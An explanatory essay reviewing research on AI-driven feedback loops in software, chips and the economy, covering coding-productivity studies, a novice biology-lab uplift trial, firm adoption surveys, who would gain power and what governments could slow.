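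The room for improvement also affects how fast a loop can run. With $r$ at 1.2 and $\lambda$ at 1, the growth rate rises as $A^{1/6}$. A software loop with room to improve by 13 powers of ten could become about 150 times as fast by the time it reached its ceiling, while one that stalled after a thousandfold gain would become only about three times as fast. Both figures are too high, because $r$ would fall as the loop neared its ceiling.

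At the threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues assume, 13 powers of ten correspond to about 27 years of software progress. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the same room for improvement equals about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and that chip technology could add about two more. Their estimate assumes that the recent relationship between effective compute and capability will hold, but they can't know whether it will at levels far beyond any existing model.

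### Abilities that feed the loop and abilities that don't

Effective compute is a single number, but AI has many capabilities, and only some of them help to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues divide capabilities into narrow ones, which improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise economic output. The core feedback loop depends only on narrow capabilities, so it could accelerate even if broad ones hardly improved.

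Let $p$ be the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Then

$$g_{\text{broad}} = p \times g_A$$

If $p$ is constant, broad capabilities accelerate whenever efficiency does. But $p$ may fall as AI becomes more efficient. Suppose the software loop has a total strength of 1.2, so that a tenfold gain in efficiency raises $g_A$ by a factor of $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. If that gain also cuts $p$ in half, broad capabilities grow 0.8 times as fast as before, so AI research would speed up while progress in most other uses of AI slowed down.

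The most likely reason for such a split is that AI learns fastest where a program can score its answers, as with code and formal proofs. No program can check within minutes whether a hospital's staffing plan is good. Ord makes a similar point about measures of progress. Even with unlimited effective compute, AI might plateau on tasks where nobody can score the answers reliably.

Cunningham and colleagues call their two-way division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and coding as well as AI research, and might produce solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry. The rapid gains in mathematics and coding fit a narrow acceleration, but they also fit a broad one that started with the easiest subjects, so they don't favor either explanation. The same is true of METR's finding that the benchmark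 scores of Anthropic's models are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, since benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers.

A narrow acceleration might also turn into a broad one. An AI searching only for higher benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning after its release. Either discovery would help with subjects that have little training data. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that the split would last, although nobody knows whether narrow systems are likely to find such methods.

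### Growth spurts

Uneven abilities can also stall progress inside the laboratory, in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. When the computing costs of two necessary parts of training add up, overall efficiency $A$ follows from the efficiencies of the two parts:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose that both parts start at 1, so $A$ is 0.5, and that AI can improve only the second part.

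| $A_2$ | $A$ | Overall gain so far | Effect of a further 1% gain in $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 times | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 times | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 times | 0.01% |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 2 times | 0 |

Unlimited progress on the second part only doubles overall efficiency. Most of that gain comes early, so the first results could look like the start of an explosion. If AI improved the second part tenfold and later learned to improve the first part tenfold as well, the later improvement would raise overall efficiency from 0.91 to 5. This second spurt would be three times as large as the first.

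Individual parts of the process may also have little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its theoretical speed, optimisation can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to record which kinds of algorithm AI improves most. If nearly all the gains came from parts with little room left to improve, the acceleration would probably be short.

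### From written code to software in use

Software development provides the best evidence of how gains in one task spread to finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

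| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Counting lines of code probably exaggerates the benefit, because AI can easily write more lines than a task needs. But the gain also keeps shrinking at later stages, because people still have to review changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. With that value and equal weights, the formula used earlier for labour and computing power implies that an unlimited supply of AI output would raise the next stage's output by only 26 per cent. Agents that can take over some of the later work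 could raise it further.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a larger share of apps had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

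These results apply more to the economy than to the software loop. An AI laboratory doesn't need customers to discover its training code, so the last stages of the chain hardly matter to it. The review stage does matter, and code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Results also vary widely between studies. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, traces a widely quoted figure of 55 per cent faster work to a vendor's trial of one task that took about two hours. A later field experiment found that output rose by 26 per cent, while METR's trial with early-2025 tools found that developers worked 19 per cent more slowly. The review cites surveys by DORA, a research programme on software teams, in which individuals gained while their organisations delivered less. These results fit a weak-link account better than the view that AI is bad at programming.

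AI coding tools spread quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. The US lead over other countries was modest and shrinking. Narrow gains in writing code may therefore spread between countries faster than they lead to useful products.

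### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models already did better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge would help novices do physical laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others could use only the internet.

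Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that this comparison could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. AI helped most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

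The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how an experienced person holds the equipment.

The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and stronger ones might make fewer mistakes. Its participants were also beginners, while a laboratory in a hurry would give AI to experienced scientists. But the results are good evidence that a high score on a written test can overstate what people achieve in practical work.

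### Adoption by firms

Most firms report even smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published by Yotzov and colleagues in 2026, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected productivity to rise by an average of 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, which implies slightly fewer workers.

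The survey covers years when AI was much weaker, and executives may not notice how their staff use it. Output figures also miss benefits that people don't pay for. In experiments, people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and the total was well above the revenue of the companies that sell them. Even so, the survey offers little support for the view that better AI raises output quickly enough to power the economic loop. Revenue at a company such as Anthropic can grow 14-fold in a year while most of its potential customers see no change in their results.

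### Whether better software would unlock the physical world

Some researchers expect these gaps to close suddenly once AI passes human ability. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft approaching the speed of light within a year or two. In her view, technological progress depends mostly on how many capable minds work on it, and AI would supply an enormous number.

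Fruit flies are one reason to take fast physical change seriously. A fly develops from egg to adult in about seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and colleagues therefore think it conceivable that machines could also double their numbers in days. But they concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that flexible computers might take longer to make. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence.

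Engineering calculations provide a better argument. Damon Binder, who also used government tables to estimate how fast a robot economy could double, has designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He finds that the system could double within weeks. Chip production on Earth has room to expand an estimated 300,000-fold, which would take about 18 doublings. That would take 18 years at one doubling a year, but only about one year at one every three weeks. However, chip production needs more than solar panels, and it could grow only as fast as the slowest-growing input allowed.

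Before robots are ready, AI could also change physical work by directing human workers. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* argues that this requires only better thinking and could in principle spread quickly, if people and regulators adapt. The biology trial tested something similar on a small scale, and mid-2025 models helped only modestly.

The case for delay is that new technologies take repeated rounds of building and testing. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with nine months of design and three months of construction and testing. Instant design would cut the project from ten years to two and a half. To go faster, AI would have to build and test more quickly, or predict results so well that engineers could skip some rounds. If they could skip half, the project would take 15 months. Much of the disagreement is about how many rounds are needed. The number is probably small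 for a better solar panel and much larger for a machine unlike anything that exists.

Epoch AI thinks the first half of Cotra's argument, that AI would improve very rapidly after AI research is automated, is quite plausible. It says almost nobody has examined the second half. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. Such work has succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first one reached space 41 years later, which shows that a correct calculation can precede the hardware by decades. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that succeeded and that a list of failures might look much worse.

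Institutions could cause further delay. Cunningham and colleagues expect laws, regulators and infrastructure to lag behind rapidly improving AI, and they suggest that the cost of moving workers between jobs may rise with the speed of the change. Some delays would protect people, as safety trials for medicines do. A country might remove others if it saw a rival expanding quickly.

### Who would gain power

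How an acceleration happens affects who controls it. The table combines Davidson and colleagues' analysis of three kinds of explosion with what the different feedback loops imply for other sectors and outside observers.

| Form | Sectors that change first | Who has control | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | AI research, coding, other work that programs can check | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States | Little until a company releases a model |
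| Software and chip technology | Chip design and chip equipment | The same companies, with chip suppliers in allied countries | New kinds of chip and orders for new equipment |
| Whole economy | Office jobs, then construction, energy and manufacturing | Many companies and countries | Changes in jobs, output and demand for electricity |
| Faster research without self-sustaining acceleration | AI research and coding | Whoever can keep adding staff, chips and money | Faster releases while spending keeps growing |

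An explosion that ran through industry would favour countries that can build quickly. Davidson and colleagues mention China and Saudi Arabia, which combine a strong industrial base with permissive regulation, and they think authoritarian governments may also be able to keep savings rates higher. So spreading power among more countries would not necessarily give their citizens more power.

In the software case, the concern is that one project could pull so far ahead that its leaders might use AI to seize political power. How likely this is depends partly on how much software can improve. If it could improve only a thousandfold, the leader would stall at that limit, and a rival three months behind would catch up three months later, provided that both faced the same limit. If it could improve by 13 powers of ten, the leader would have much longer to use its advantage.

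How far the gains extend also depends on how many kinds of work the AI does well. An AI that excelled only at coding and mathematics could not run a country's factories, though it might be very good at hacking their computers. Governments could miss an acceleration limited to these skills if they watched only economic output, or expect economic changes that didn't come if they watched only benchmarks.

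### What a government or company could slow

The software loop depends on computing power that laboratories already have, so restrictions on new chips would do little to slow it at first. A laboratory or government could instead limit how many existing chips go to AI research. In the research equation with $\lambda$ at 1, halving the chips makes every doubling of efficiency take twice as long. Halving them doesn't change $r$, so a loop above the threshold would still accelerate, but later.

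A rule that kept people in charge of some of the work could do more, because it would deliberately create a weak link. Reserving 5 per cent of research tasks for people would limit the speed-up to 20 times if nothing could replace those tasks, but to 400 times if $\sigma$ were 0.5. The protection therefore depends on choosing tasks that AI can't work around. Ord also mentions monthly limits on capability gains and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement. A monthly limit would need a measure of capability that laboratories could not easily game.

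The chip-technology loop depends on a few companies that make chips and the machines for producing them. The companies' home governments could slow the loop by restricting equipment or factory capacity, both of which are much harder to hide than a new training method. Such restrictions would take months or years to have much effect, because existing chips would keep running.

Governments could slow the economic loop by limiting building permits, grid connections and the use of AI in particular jobs. Each of these limits would affect only a small part of the economy, and companies can move projects elsewhere. Yet Cunningham and colleagues argue that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow the growth of revenue, which pays for more computing power. They also note that the Trump administration, despite its earlier hands-off approach, responded to Claude Mythos with new policies,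 so political obstacles may appear sooner than expected from past policy.
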